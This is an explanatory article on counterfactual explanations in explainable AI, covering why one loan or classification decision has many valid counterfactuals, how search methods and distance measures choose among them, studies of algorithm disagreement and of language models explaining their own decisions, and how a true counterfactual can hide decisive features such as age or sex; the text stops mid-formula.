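# When one model decision has many valid counterfactual explanations

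## What is a counterfactual explanation, and why does one decision have several?

A counterfactual explanation describes how a person's case would have had to differ for an automated system to decide it differently. For example, when a bank's software refuses a loan, the bank may tell the applicant that she would have got it with an income of £45,000 a year instead of £30,000. Such explanations are part of explainable AI, a research field that tries to make the outputs of machine-learning models understandable to the people who use them or are affected by them. Producing one requires the facts of the case and a way to run the model again on altered facts, but no description of how the model works inside.

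Much of the literature goes back to *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), which is also the source of the loan example. It was written during a dispute over whether the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. A modern model's internal state can include millions of variables, which a layperson has little hope of following, and companies have trade secrets to protect. Wachter and colleagues therefore proposed reporting the external facts on which a decision depended. They wanted these explanations to help the person understand why the model reached the decision, give grounds for contesting an adverse one, and show what would have to change for a better result in future under the current model.

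The bank could usually have given the applicant a different explanation that was just as true. Perhaps a smaller debt or a permanent job would also have got her the loan. Wachter and colleagues noted from the start that many such statements are possible for one decision, and that a diverse set will often be more informative than the single nearest one. So whoever explains the decision has to pick one, offer several or list them all, and people disagree about which of these counts as explaining it.

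### A lender with a points system

A classifier is a rule that assigns every case to one of a fixed set of classes, here "approve" and "refuse". It may be a handwritten scorecard or a neural network trained on past loans, and it takes in each case as a list of features, such as age and income. Each possible case can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per feature. The decision boundary is the line or surface that divides approved cases from refused ones. A counterfactual for a refused applicant is an altered version of her that falls on the approved side of the boundary.

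The actual case is *x* = (*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ), with one value for each of the *n* features, and the model's decision on it is *f*(*x*). A counterfactual is any *x′* with *f*(*x′*) ≠ *f*(*x*). The counterfactual explanation states the changes that lead from *x* to *x′* while everything else stays the same. Software that searches for counterfactuals can return an *x′* that doesn't flip the decision, so a counterfactual is called valid if it does. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, ran the search method of Wachter and colleagues on 3,755 predictions from each of two types of model. It produced a confirmed flip in 92% of cases for one type and 89% for the other.

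Now take a lender who approves at 10 points. A 62-year-old applicant has 7, so he is 3 short. Four changes would add points:

| Feature | Now | Changed to | Points added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 62 | under 60 | 3 |
| Income | current level | €10,000 higher | 2 |
| Debt | some outstanding | none | 2 |
| Contract | not permanent | permanent | 1 |

His score is 7 + 3*a* + 2*i* + 2*d* + *c*, where *a*, *i*, *d* and *c* stand for the four changes, each 1 if made and 0 if not. There are fifteen ways to make at least one change. Three of them (income alone, debt alone and contract alone) leave the score below 10, and the other twelve are valid counterfactuals.

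Eight of the twelve sets include at least one unnecessary change. Being under 60 is enough by itself, so the seven sets that combine it with other changes include more than the applicant needs. Without the age change, any two of the other three are enough: income and debt add 4 points, income and contract add 3, and debt and contract add 3. All three together would add 5, so any one of them could be dropped. That leaves four sets in which every change is necessary: {age}, {income, debt}, {income, contract} and {debt, contract}. Income and debt together take him to 11, which is more than he needs, but neither change is enough alone.

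A decision need not have several sets like these. Bertossi (2020), in *Declarative Approaches to Counterfactual Explanations for Classification*, works through a small table with three yes-or-no features and one case to explain. That case has three valid counterfactuals: changing the second feature, changing the first and second, or changing the second and third. Changing the second feature is enough by itself, so only the first counterfactual contains no superfluous changes. Changing all three features at once, however, brings back the original decision. This cannot happen with the lender, where points only add up, but a trained model may well behave this way. Checking that a set of changes contains nothing superfluous then requires testing every smaller set inside it, not just those with a single change removed.

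### What "minimal" means

Most definitions say that a counterfactual explanation gives the smallest or minimal change that flips the decision, but people use "minimal" to mean two different things.

A set of changes is subset-minimal if it flips the decision and no smaller part of it does. All four sets above are subset-minimal. The closest counterfactual is the valid one with the smallest distance from the actual case, under a stated distance measure. If distance is the number of features that change, the applicant's one closest counterfactual is being under 60, at a distance of one, and the three pairs are at a distance of two. Under a different measure, one of the pairs could be the closest. A lender who promises "the minimal change" could therefore mean the single closest counterfactual or any of the four subset-minimal sets.

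Bertossi calls a set of changes an "s-explanation" if it is minimal under inclusion and a "c-explanation" if it has the fewest changes. Every c-explanation is also an s-explanation, because a smaller part that still worked would have fewer changes. The reverse is not always true, as the three pairs show. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) makes the same point about sufficient reasons, which are minimal sets of a case's actual values that guarantee the decision whatever the other features are. Its example is the rule "*x*₁, or both *x*₂ and *x*₃", applied to a case where all three hold. The value of *x*₁ alone guarantees the outcome. The values of *x*₂ and *x*₃ together also guarantee it, and neither can be dropped, so they form a sufficient reason even though the set is twice as large.

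Several counterfactuals can also tie for closest. In an example from Ignatiev and colleagues, the model outputs yes if *x*₁ and *x*₂ both hold or if *x*₃ holds. When only *x*₁ holds, switching on either *x*₂ or *x*₃ flips the decision, each at a distance of one. They also counted such ties on real data, using tree ensembles (models that add up the outputs of many small decision trees) for 21 public datasets. For the 3,327 predictions where the count finished within five minutes, the number of counterfactuals tied for the fewest changed features ranged from 1 to 17,697, with a median of 19. These numbers are high partly because two new values for the same feature count separately whenever the trees place them in different intervals, so 19 ties may involve only a handful of different features. But the figures leave out the 428 predictions that ran out of time, which probably had the most ties.

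The lender's features are all yes-or-no, but when features can vary continuously, a decision may have infinitely many minimal counterfactuals. Suppose another lender scores only income and debt, giving one point for every €5,000 of extra income and one for every €2,000 of debt paid off, with fractions in between. An applicant to this lender is also 3 points short. If he gains *u* points through income and *v* points through debt, the decision boundary is the line *u* + *v* = 3. He can reach it by only earning €15,000 more, by only paying off €6,000, or by any combination that adds up to 3 points, such as earning €10,000 more and paying off €2,000. Each of these counterfactuals is minimal in the sense that he can't reduce one change without enlarging the other.

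Only the two ends of the stretch pass the subset test, because each mixture changes both features when changing one would be enough. Bertossi says explicitly that his ordering compares which features change and ignores their new values. An applicant who could raise their income by €5,000 but never by €15,000 would still find the mixtures useful. Which point is closest again depends on the measure of distance, and under some measures all points on the stretch are equally close.

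### Where the variety comes from

The four sets for the 62-year-old depend only on the scorecard and his details, so they exist whether or not anyone asks for an explanation. *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity* (Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci, 2020) gives a similar example from earlier work, in which one fixed model denies a person credit. The model would have approved her if she had three credit cards instead of five, a debt of $1,000 instead of $3,250, or both a savings account and a retirement account, neither of which she has.

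Explanations also vary because explainers use different selection rules. A selection rule determines which valid counterfactual the recipient gets, and it includes the distance measure, any constraints on what may change, the random seed of the search and the way of breaking ties. Two banks could use the same scorecard and give the 62-year-old different explanations. One measures distance by the number of features changed and tells him about his age, while the other leaves out features that nobody can alter and tells him about his debt and his contract. Brughmans, Melis and Martens (2023), in *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations*, point out that the popularity of counterfactual explanations has led to a boom in algorithms for generating them, and that these do not all give the same explanation for the same case. Their explanations can differ and all be valid only if the decision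 has more than one valid counterfactual.

The lender could also have trained another model that predicts defaults equally well but draws its decision boundary elsewhere, and the applicant's counterfactuals would have been different. This matters to someone who spends two years paying off a debt on a bank's advice and then finds that the bank has replaced its model. Pawelczyk and colleagues study that risk. It is a separate problem, and holding the model fixed removes it but leaves the variety among counterfactuals and selection rules. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) reports that changing the model's random seed altered the counterfactuals less than changing the procedure for generating them. This suggests that a fixed model still leaves many counterfactuals to choose from, but a new seed is a mild change, so the result does not settle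 what would happen if a bank swapped a neural network for a scorecard.

### The Rashomon effect

The term "Rashomon effect" is used for both the multiplicity of models and the multiplicity of counterfactuals. It comes from Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film *Rashomon*, in which several people give different accounts of a samurai's murder. Leo Breiman brought the term into statistics in 2001 to mean that many models can fit the same data about equally well. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) still use it in this sense in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, and they call the collection of models that perform about as well as the best one the Rashomon set. They compared seven types of model on loan data from the American credit-scoring company FICO, and accuracy on new cases ranged from about 70% to 74%. The logistic regression relied heavily on one feature that another, equally accurate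 model did not rely on at all.

In his textbook chapter *Counterfactual Explanations*, Christoph Molnar uses "Rashomon effect" to mean that there are multiple ways to flip a single decision of a fixed model. Hasan and Talbert (2022) follow his usage in *Mitigating the Rashomon Effect in Counterfactual Explanation*, and *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) calls the same thing "the Rashomon problem".

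Counterfactuals for the same decision do not contradict one another, though Molnar says they do because one may change feature A while another leaves A as it is and changes B. In the loan example, one counterfactual makes the applicant younger, while another keeps him at 62 but gives him a higher income and a permanent contract. The statement that he would have had the loan if he had been under 60 doesn't rule out other changes that would also have worked. Keeping the remaining features constant is part of the hypothetical, not a piece of advice. All four of the lender's statements can be true together, and they would conflict only if each were presented as the only way to get the loan. The witnesses in the film cannot all be right about who killed the samurai, so the comparison suits Breiman's rival models better than it suits counterfactuals.

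### One, several or all

One decision can have many true counterfactuals even when none of them contradict each other. In his chapter, Molnar imagines someone who has generated 23 counterfactuals for one case and must decide whether to report all of them or only the best, a choice complicated by the possibility that all 23 are fairly good and very different from each other. He says each project has to settle this for itself. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Explanation Hacking*, think that a complex model could yield thousands of counterfactuals for a single decision, and they regard filtering them as one of the central challenges for these methods. According to the LMU Munich lecture slides *Interpretable Machine Learning*, many methods return one counterfactual, some return a diverse set, and others rank the candidates or let the user choose.

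One view of these practices is that the selected counterfactual is the explanation. On this view, the 62-year-old has his answer whether he is told about his age or about his debt and contract. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019) give this view some support in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, where they draw on philosophy and the social sciences to argue that a good answer to a why-question is selective.

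A second view is that the explanation is a diverse set of counterfactuals. The lender might report {age} alongside {debt, contract}, which have no feature in common. Hasan and Talbert want the set to be small because they fear that someone with too many options will feel overwhelmed and pick an unsuitable one. They generate up to ten counterfactuals per case, then narrow them to a few using a game between two simulated players. The game accounts for factors such as how hard each feature is to change and how willing the person is to change it.

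The remaining candidate is the complete list, which Ignatiev and colleagues express as a single logical statement. They start from the account of counterfactuals associated with the philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, in which "if A had been so, B would have been so" is true when B holds in all the closest possible situations where A does. Their statement joins every closest counterfactual with "or". In their three-feature example, it is "if *x*₂ or *x*₃ had held, the model's output would have been yes". The contents of a complete list still depend on what "minimal" means. For the 62-year-old, the list has four entries if it includes every subset-minimal counterfactual, but only one if it is limited to those that change the fewest features.

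Which of the three candidates looks best depends partly on what the explanation is for. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh describe a 65-year-old whom a bank's model turns down for a loan. He would have got it if he had been five to ten years younger, or if he had owed $50,000 less and earned $20,000 more a year. They stipulate that age weighed most in the decision. The counterfactual about age therefore helps him understand what happened, though he can't act on it. He can act on the one about debt and income, but it leaves out the main factor. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* argues that no procedure will generate a single counterfactual that suffices for contesting a decision. It proposes letting the person affected query the model several times, but they would need some idea of what evidence to look for, and if the number of queries is limited, they would still have to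 choose which ones to make.

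## Why do different methods return different counterfactuals for the same decision?

A program that searches for counterfactuals needs a way to rank them. Wachter and colleagues proposed giving every candidate *x′* a score and returning the one with the lowest score, which is still a common starting point.

### The cost of a candidate

The cost has two parts:

cost(*x′*) = *λ* · (*f*(*x′*) − *y′*)² + *d*(*x*, *x′*)

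In this formula, *f*(*x′*) is the model's numerical score for the altered case, before it is converted to a yes or no, and *y′* is the score the applicant needs. The first part penalizes missing that score, in proportion to the square of the gap. The second part, *d*(*x*, *x′*), is the distance between the actual case and the altered one. *λ* sets how much a miss matters compared with distance.

If *λ* is small, the candidate that minimizes the objective stays close to the applicant and misses the target. For example, if an applicant to the lender who scores only income and debt is 3 points short, and each point gained adds one unit of distance, the search minimizes *λ*(3 − *u*)² + *u*, where *u* is the number of points gained. The minimum is at *u* = 3 − 1/(2*λ*), which is 2.5 points when *λ* = 1, 2.95 when *λ* = 10 and 2.995 when *λ* = 100. The lender would still refuse the applicant in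 each case. Wachter and colleagues therefore raise *λ* until the score is close enough to the target. Whoever runs the search decides what "close enough" means, and a loose tolerance can produce a supposed counterfactual that leaves the applicant just short.

For the distance they recommend

*d*(*x*, *x′*) = Σₖ |*x*ₖ − *x′*ₖ| / MADₖ

This distance divides the size of the change in each feature *k*, ignoring its direction, by MADₖ and adds up the results. MAD stands for median absolute deviation, which measures how much a feature typically varies in a dataset, usually the one used to train the model. It is the median of the gaps between each case's value and the feature's median.

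Suppose five past applicants earned €24,000, €28,000, €30,000, €35,000 and €60,000. The median income is €30,000, and the applicants' incomes differ from it by €6,000, €2,000, €0, €5,000 and €30,000. The median of these differences, the median absolute deviation (MAD), is €5,000. Dividing a €10,000 raise by the MAD gives a distance of 2. The MAD would still be €5,000 if the highest earner made €1 million, so a few extreme cases don't distort the scale.

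Dividing by the MAD makes euros comparable with years, but it doesn't work when more than half the people in the dataset share the same value, because the MAD is then zero. This happens with nearly every yes-or-no feature. A lender who wants to include "permanent contract" in the formula has to choose another divisor for it, and that choice affects whether the contract ever appears in an explanation.

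### One model, two units of measurement

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, report that the literature has mostly settled on this distance. They object that the spread of the data is a somewhat arbitrary scale for the person who has to make the changes. One lender's data might make one more year in the job equivalent to $5,000 of annual income, while a competitor's data might make the same year equivalent to $10,000. The two lenders could then give different explanations.

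The same thing can happen with a single model. Suppose it has refused an applicant who would have been approved with either €8,000 more income or one more year in her job:

| Income that counts as one year | Distance of €8,000 more income | Distance of one more year | Closest counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| €5,000 | 1.6 | 1 | One more year in the job |
| €10,000 | 0.8 | 1 | €8,000 more income |

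The returned counterfactual changes when €8,000 counts as one year, even though the model, the applicant and the two available counterfactuals are the same in both rows. A lender might move from one row to the other just by calculating the MADs from five years of applications instead of one.

The closest counterfactual also depends on how the changes are added up. Wachter's formula is a version of the L1 distance, which adds the sizes of the changes. The L2 distance, the ordinary straight-line distance, squares the changes, adds them and takes the square root. Suppose that partial changes also count, so that half the raise plus half a year would be enough. L1 still puts the whole change into one feature, as in the table, while L2 spreads it over both, so the two scales and two distances give four different closest counterfactuals. Under L2, the closest is about €2,250 more income and 8.6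 more months in the job if €5,000 counts as much as a year, and about €4,900 and 4.7 months if €10,000 does.

Barocas and colleagues prefer to measure distance by the money, effort or time a change would take. But that differs from person to person, and the lender rarely knows how hard a change would be for a particular applicant. Changing one feature can also change others. If the applicant waits six months for a raise, she needs a raise of only €4,000, because the extra six months in her job count as well. If she gets the raise by changing employer, she loses her years in the job and may be refused again.

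### Criteria, random order and early stopping

Distance is only one of the usual criteria. Sparsity means changing few features, on the grounds that people find short explanations easier to follow. Plausibility means the altered case should resemble real ones. Brughmans and colleagues give an example of an implausible counterfactual, which advises someone to wait 200 years for a loan. Actionability means leaving out changes the person can't make. People usually treat these criteria as marks of a good counterfactual, but when software ranks or excludes candidates by them, they also affect which counterfactuals it returns.

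For the 62-year-old from the points system, a method that optimises only for sparsity changes just his age. An actionability constraint rules out age and leaves three options that tie at two changes each: income and debt, income and contract, or debt and contract. If hardly any past applicants over 60 had a permanent contract, a plausibility requirement would probably favour income and debt.

Otherwise the search procedure has to break the tie. A program might make the four changes one at a time in random order and stop as soon as the lender would approve. There are 24 possible orders. In six of them, age comes first and the program reports age alone. In another six, age comes second and the program reports age together with an unnecessary change. The other twelve orders produce the three pairs, four times each. If the program also prunes, removing unnecessary changes before it reports, it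 reports age alone half the time and each pair one time in six. The random seed, the number that fixes the order, determines which of these the applicant gets.

Real software has settings for these steps. SEDC, one of the algorithms that Brughmans and colleagues tested, has options to stop at the first solution and to prune. They turned pruning on and the stopping option off. They also note that some algorithms are random enough to return a different explanation on each run.

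### Ten algorithms on 40 datasets

To measure how much the choice of algorithm matters, Brughmans and colleagues trained two classifiers on each of 40 public two-class tabular datasets: a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and a neural network. They explained 200 randomly chosen cases per classifier with each of twelve methods, for a total of 192,000 explanations. Ten of the methods produce counterfactuals. The other two are SHAP, which divides the model's score among the features, and Anchors, which looks for an if-then rule under which the decision stays the same whatever values the other features take. For SHAP, they counted the seven most important features as the explanation.

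One of their cases comes from Adult, a dataset of American census records often used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The person is a 26-year-old widow who works in local government, and the model predicts that she earns less. The ten counterfactual algorithms gave these results, with 14 features available to change:

| Algorithm | Features changed | What changes |
|---|---|---|
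| NICE (prox), NICE (spars) | 1 | Capital gain, from $0 to $8,614 |
| DiCE | 2 | Age to 50, capital gain to $28,533 |
| GeCo | 5 | Marital status, race, age to 17, survey weight, country |
| SEDC | 6 | Marital status, relationship, sex, age to 39, two education features |
| NICE (none), NICE (plaus) | 6 | Race, age to 43, survey weight, capital gain to $8,614, hours, country |
| WIT | 7 | Marital status, relationship, race, age to 29, survey weight, occupation, country |
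| CFproto | 10 | Everything except marital status, race, capital gain and capital loss |
| CBR | – | No counterfactual found |

A capital gain of $8,614 is enough by itself to change the decision. NICE (plaus) includes the same gain plus five unnecessary changes, so its counterfactual is valid but not subset-minimal. SEDC changes her record to that of a never-married man whose relationship is "wife". GeCo raises her survey weight, the number of people her record represents, from 195,693 to 195,695.

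The study sums up such differences with two measures. Let *F* be the set of all features and *E*₁, …, *E*ₙ the sets of features that the *n* explanations change. Relative feature exclusion is the share of features that at least one explanation leaves out:

|(*F* ∖ *E*₁) ∪ … ∪ (*F* ∖ *E*ₙ)| / |*F*|

Relative feature span is the share that at least one explanation includes:

|*E*₁ ∪ … ∪ *E*ₙ| / |*F*|

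For the widow, CFproto changes ten features and WIT changes seven, including five that both change. Together they change 12 of the 14 features, a span of 85.7%. Nine features are not changed by one or both methods, so the exclusion is 64.3%. The article gives 57.1%, which appears to be an error, since it also correctly reports the overlap as five features out of 14.

The averages over all the datasets were as follows:

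| Measure | Random forest | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion, ten counterfactual algorithms | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Exclusion, with SHAP and Anchors | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Span, ten counterfactual algorithms | 62.1% | 63.3% |
| Span, with SHAP and Anchors | 73.9% | 72.8% |

Brughmans and colleagues report these same averages in their 2023 preprint and in the version published in 2024. They conclude that anyone with access to all ten algorithms can exclude almost any feature from an explanation and can often include a chosen one.

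The amount of disagreement varied greatly by dataset, with a span of about 20% on a chess dataset and 100% on several others. Neither the number of features nor the classifier's performance explained this variation well. The type of algorithm also mattered. Six of the ten algorithms aim for plausibility as well as small changes, and together they had a span of 57.5% with random forests and 59.2% with neural networks. The four that aim only for small changes had spans of 37.4% and 35.6%. Whether the classifier was a random forest or a neural network made almost no difference, and the spans for the two had a correlation above 99%.

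### What the percentages measure

Exclusion would be high even if the algorithms agreed, so a value of 99.6% does not mean that they disagree almost totally. Exclusion is the share of features that at least one explanation leaves unchanged, and short explanations leave most features unchanged. If all ten algorithms had changed only the widow's capital gain, they would have agreed perfectly, and the exclusion would still have been 13 out of 14, or 92.9%. NICE (spars) changes 15.7% of the features on average with random forests, so its exclusion is 84.3% even when it is the only method measured.

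Span has the opposite weakness, because unnecessary changes raise it. NICE (none) returns a complete real record from the training data, while the other NICE variants copy only some of that record's values. With random forests, NICE (none) changes 44.4% of the features on average, nearly three times as many as NICE (spars). These include every feature that NICE (spars) changes, so most of the changes aren't needed to flip the decision. Adding the other four algorithms to the six plausibility algorithms raises the total span by less than five percentage points. Some of the 62–63% therefore comes from unnecessary changes, though the published figures don't show how much.

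GeCo alone changes about 74% of the features on average, yet all ten algorithms together supposedly change only 62–63%. This is impossible if both averages cover the same cases, because the combined set includes every feature GeCo changes. Perhaps the GeCo average leaves out cases in which GeCo found no counterfactual.

Comparing the algorithms in pairs gives better evidence of disagreement. For two explanations *A* and *B*, Brughmans and colleagues calculated the share of *A*'s features that *B* leaves out. NICE (spars) and SEDC both aim only for small changes, but with random forests SEDC left out 63% of the features that NICE (spars) changed. SEDC changes 38.3% of the features on average, so it would have left out about 62% if it had chosen them at random. The true overlap may be somewhat better than chance if the study counted failed searches as sharing no features. NICE (prox) and NICE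 (spars), which use the same search with slightly different goals, agreed much more. NICE (spars) left out only 17% of the features that NICE (prox) changed, and NICE (prox) left out 8% of those that NICE (spars) changed.

This is less than the near-total disagreement the exclusion figure suggests, but it is still a lot for methods with the same stated aim. Sharing a criterion like "small changes" evidently isn't enough to make two programs give the same answer. They would also have to use the same scales, starting point and search order.

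Stefanowski (2026) writes in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* that there are no clear guidelines for judging counterfactuals by any single measure other than validity. Researchers who introduce a new algorithm generally show that it beats older ones on selected criteria, and many optimisation methods minimise a formula that includes their criteria. Many of the criteria conflict, and Stefanowski sees no single best method in the published experiments.

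He and his colleagues suggest running several algorithms on the same case and discarding every dominated candidate, meaning one that another candidate matches or beats on every criterion and beats on at least one. If too many are left, they choose the one closest to an ideal point that has the best value on each criterion. For the widow, the first step would probably keep both the capital gain alone, which needs the fewest changes, and the NICE (none) record, which belongs to a real person. The second step needs a distance too, measured across criteria, so the scaling problem returns and someone still has to decide how many extra changes a more realistic case is worth.

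### Language models that explain their own decisions

A user can ask a large language model directly how the input would have had to differ to change the decision, instead of running a search. Nobody then specifies a cost function, so the counterfactual the user gets depends on how the model responds to the request.

*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works with seven models. The models made yes-or-no predictions from two to four features, such as whether a house of a given size would cost more than $1.5 million. Each dataset contained every allowed combination of values (between 1,600 and 1,936). The researchers had each model judge every combination, so they knew exactly where its decision boundary lay and which counterfactual was closest. They measured closeness with Gower's distance, which for numerical features expresses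 each change as a fraction of the feature's range and averages the fractions.

When asked simply for a counterfactual, the models nearly always flipped their own prediction but changed the input far more than necessary. OpenAI's o3 flipped its prediction every time, but on the heart disease data its counterfactuals were on average 0.50 further from the original input than the closest one, on a scale where 1 is the distance between opposite extremes of the dataset. When o3 had to make a house expensive, it returned the largest house in the dataset in 46% of cases. Across all models and datasets, only 2.9% of answers were a closest counterfactual.

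The researchers then asked for the smallest possible change. On the income data, the average share of valid answers fell from 97% to 36%. The valid answers were now very close to the boundary, but most answers stopped short of it. The share that hit a closest counterfactual rose only to 14.9%. The choice of distance does not explain the drop in validity. When the researchers repeated the test with Wachter's MAD-weighted distance, using Llama 3.3 70B on the house prices, validity fell from 100% to 13%.

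Poor arithmetic doesn't explain it either, at least for the stronger models. Given four houses, o3 identified the closest one in all 1,000 trials. Mayne and colleagues read 30 of DeepSeek-R1 70B's reasoning traces and found no explicit attempt by the model to predict its own response to the altered house. The traces often referred to an external model's decision boundary. Instructions to make such predictions raised validity only from 21% to 23%.

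The models in that study date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. Mayne and colleagues saw no clear link between general ability and success, but Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) found in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* that larger models succeeded more often. They had ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models edit movie reviews and pairs of sentences to change their own classification. The share of edits that worked rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. The two findings are compatible because Kalyvas and colleagues compared models within the same family and couldn't check whether an edit was the smallest possible. They couldn't list every possible movie review, so they measured only how much of the original text survived.

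A language model's answer also depends on what else is in the conversation. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, asked a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to rewrite a maths problem so that its own answer would become 25. The correct answer to the rewritten problem was 22, and the model answered 26 when given the problem in a new conversation. When Llama 3.3 70B rewrote descriptions of people from census data, 67% of its counterfactuals produced the intended prediction in a new conversation, compared with 99% when the conversation still included the original prediction and the request for a counterfactual. Testing counterfactuals in the same conversation can therefore make them look much more reliable than they are.

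The wording of the prompt also affects the counterfactual. When Kalyvas and colleagues asked the models to name the key evidence for their prediction before editing the text, the edits were smaller and more closely matched the words that human annotators had marked as relevant, but they flipped the prediction less often. Someone comparing the edits by eye would probably still prefer them.

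## How can a true counterfactual mislead?

Suppose the lender with the points system truthfully tells the 62-year-old that he would have got the loan with no debt and a permanent contract. If he concludes from this that his age had nothing to do with the decision, he is wrong, because the lender would have approved a 59-year-old with the same finances.

### The contradiction charge

The lender's four statements can all be true together, because each describes the model's decision on a different altered case. So Molnar's claim that counterfactuals for one decision contradict each other doesn't explain this mistake. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh cite him and repeat the claim, writing of "conflicting and mutually exclusive reasons".

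The altered cases themselves are mutually exclusive. The applicant can't be both 59 and 62, just as a traveller can't take both the train and the plane, even if either would have got her there on time.

The statements conflict only if the applicant takes each one to be the only reason for the refusal. Some wordings encourage this. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) gives three explanations for the refusal of one loan, and each begins "Credit denied because". The reason given is the size of the loan in the first, the applicant's income in the second and her credit score in the third. An applicant who received only one of these explanations would probably think it gave the only reason.

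Later in their chapter, Sullivan and Kasirzadeh accept that several counterfactuals can all be valid reasons for the same decision. They then object to leaving out the most important one, and this objection applies even when the counterfactuals don't contradict each other.

### What listeners infer from silence

The philosopher Paul Grice argued that people in a conversation expect each other to cooperate. One of the norms he described, the maxim of quantity, is to give as much information as the exchange requires and no more. Listeners assume that speakers follow this norm, so they draw conclusions from what speakers leave out. If someone asks a colleague which days he is free and he answers "Tuesday", she will assume he is busy on the other days.

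The 62-year-old can reason the same way. He asked why he didn't get the loan, and the lender, who knows the whole scorecard, mentioned his debt and his contract. He may conclude that his age didn't count against him, because the lender would surely have mentioned it if it had.

People can also mistake "if" for "only if", which linguists call conditional perfection. When a parent says "if you tidy your room, you can watch a film", the child understands that there will be no film without tidying, though the parent hasn't said so. An applicant who hears the lender's explanation this way will think he needs a permanent contract. If he can't get one, he may give up, although paying off his debt and earning €10,000 more would also have been enough.

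The lender could prevent the second mistake by adding that other changes would have worked too. That would do little to prevent the first, because the applicant would still have no particular reason to suspect his age unless the lender mentioned it.

It would take empirical research to find out how many people make these inferences when the speaker is a bank. Grice's account applies to listeners who assume the speaker is cooperative, so an applicant who expects the bank to be guarded may read less into what it leaves out.

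### Why a decisive feature is easy to leave out

In the points system, three of the four subset-minimal explanations omit age, although being under 60 would have changed the decision by itself. In any model, if one change flips the decision alone, a larger set that includes it contains an unnecessary change and so isn't subset-minimal. So if each feature has only one alternative value, a feature that can flip the decision alone appears in exactly one explanation, while weaker features can appear in many.

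Fernández-Loría and colleagues provide real examples, though they don't draw this conclusion from them. They trained a model on data from the peer-to-peer lender Lending Club to predict default risk from 12 features, and simulated a lender that refuses anyone whose risk is above 23%. They then looked for sets of features that would turn a refusal into an approval if the applicant had average values for them.

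One applicant, who wanted to borrow $28,000, had six explanations. An average loan amount would have been enough by itself to change the model's decision, but the other five explanations leave out the amount and combine income with something else, such as the length of her credit history. Another applicant had 15 explanations. Either an average loan amount or an average income would have been enough for him, yet 13 of the 15 include neither. Twelve of those 13 involve his credit score, partly because the dataset has separate features for the top and bottom of the score range.

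A lender who picked one of the 15 at random would thus usually leave out both features that were decisive on their own. Counting how often each feature appears doesn't help either. Dandl and Molnar, in their joint version of Molnar's textbook chapter, suggest such a count as one way to summarise a set of counterfactuals. In the points system, income, debt and contract each appear twice and age appears once, so the summary would rank age last even though it is worth the most points.

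### Features that nobody can change

Lenders rarely pick a counterfactual at random, and the usual criteria can make the omission systematic. Barocas and colleagues warn that explanations focused on the easiest changes might conceal that a decision depended largely on an immutable characteristic such as race. The applicant might even believe that the outcome had been under her control. They find this especially worrying because the American law that requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit is an anti-discrimination law.

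Fernández-Loría and colleagues show how a program can do this. Their search gives each change a cost and looks first for the sets of changes that move the model's score the most per unit of cost. In their example, a system warns a man that he is at high risk of a heart attack. Learning that the system wouldn't have warned a woman would not help him. If the programmer gives gender an infinite cost, the search will never select it, however much it affects the score, and will look for lower-cost changes, such as changes to several daily habits. This setting is sensible for health advice, but a lender who used it would hide any sex discrimination by the model from every applicant, perhaps unintentionally.

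Dandl and Molnar have an example in which the choice of explanation makes this difference. A model trained on German credit data gives a 58-year-old woman in an unskilled job a 24.2% probability of being a good credit risk for a 48-month car loan. A search for changes that would raise the figure above 50% produced ten counterfactuals, all of which shorten the loan. They differ in what else they change:

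| Other changes | Number of counterfactuals |
|---|---|
| Skilled job | 3 |
| Skilled job, younger | 3 |
| Male, younger | 2 |
| Male, younger, skilled job | 1 |
| Male, younger, smaller loan | 1 |

The three in the first row change the fewest features, so a lender who wanted a short explanation would choose one of them. The woman would then learn nothing about the role of her sex or age.

Dandl and Molnar take the four counterfactuals that make her male as a sign of gender bias in the model. At least one of them is weak evidence, because it also gives her a skilled job and shortens the loan by 24 months, and another counterfactual on the list shows that those two changes are enough on their own. Testing the other three would require changing her sex back and running the model again. A counterfactual that changes her sex therefore doesn't prove discrimination, but it would give her a reason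 to investigate.

### Retirement or debt

In Sullivan and Kasirzadeh's example of a 65-year-old, the bank can cite either his closeness to retirement, which weighed most in the decision, or his debt and income. They stipulate that the counterfactual about retirement was also the closest. The counterfactual about debt and income is true and useful, but they argue that it hides the most important feature and is a recommendation rather than an explanation.

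They also object that it shifts responsibility from the bank to the applicant. If the bank mentions only his debt and income, the refusal looks like a problem with his finances that he ought to fix. If it mentions his age, he can see how the bank treats older applicants and may have grounds to challenge it.

They compare this to a fire that spreads through an apartment building because the developer used flammable materials that violated safety regulations. When the tenants ask why it spread so quickly, the landlord replies that it wouldn't have spread if they had kept furniture and books away from the walls and installed several fountain walls. The answer is absurd, even though it is true in the example and the tenants could follow the advice in their next apartment.

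The fire example shows that a counterfactual can be true and actionable and still be a bad explanation. In that case, however, safety regulations had already settled who was at fault. Lenders have legitimate reasons to care about debt, and an applicant may want to know how to get a loan, so the bank's answer isn't absurd in the same way.

There is also a difficulty with saying that age "weighed most". In the points system it clearly did, because it was worth three points and nothing else was worth more than two. In a more complex model, the answer can depend on how one measures weight. Fernández-Loría and colleagues construct a model with three yes-or-no features, *A*₁, *A*₂ and *A*₃, and this score:

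*A*₁ + *A*₂ + 10*A*₁*A*₃ + 10*A*₂*A*₃

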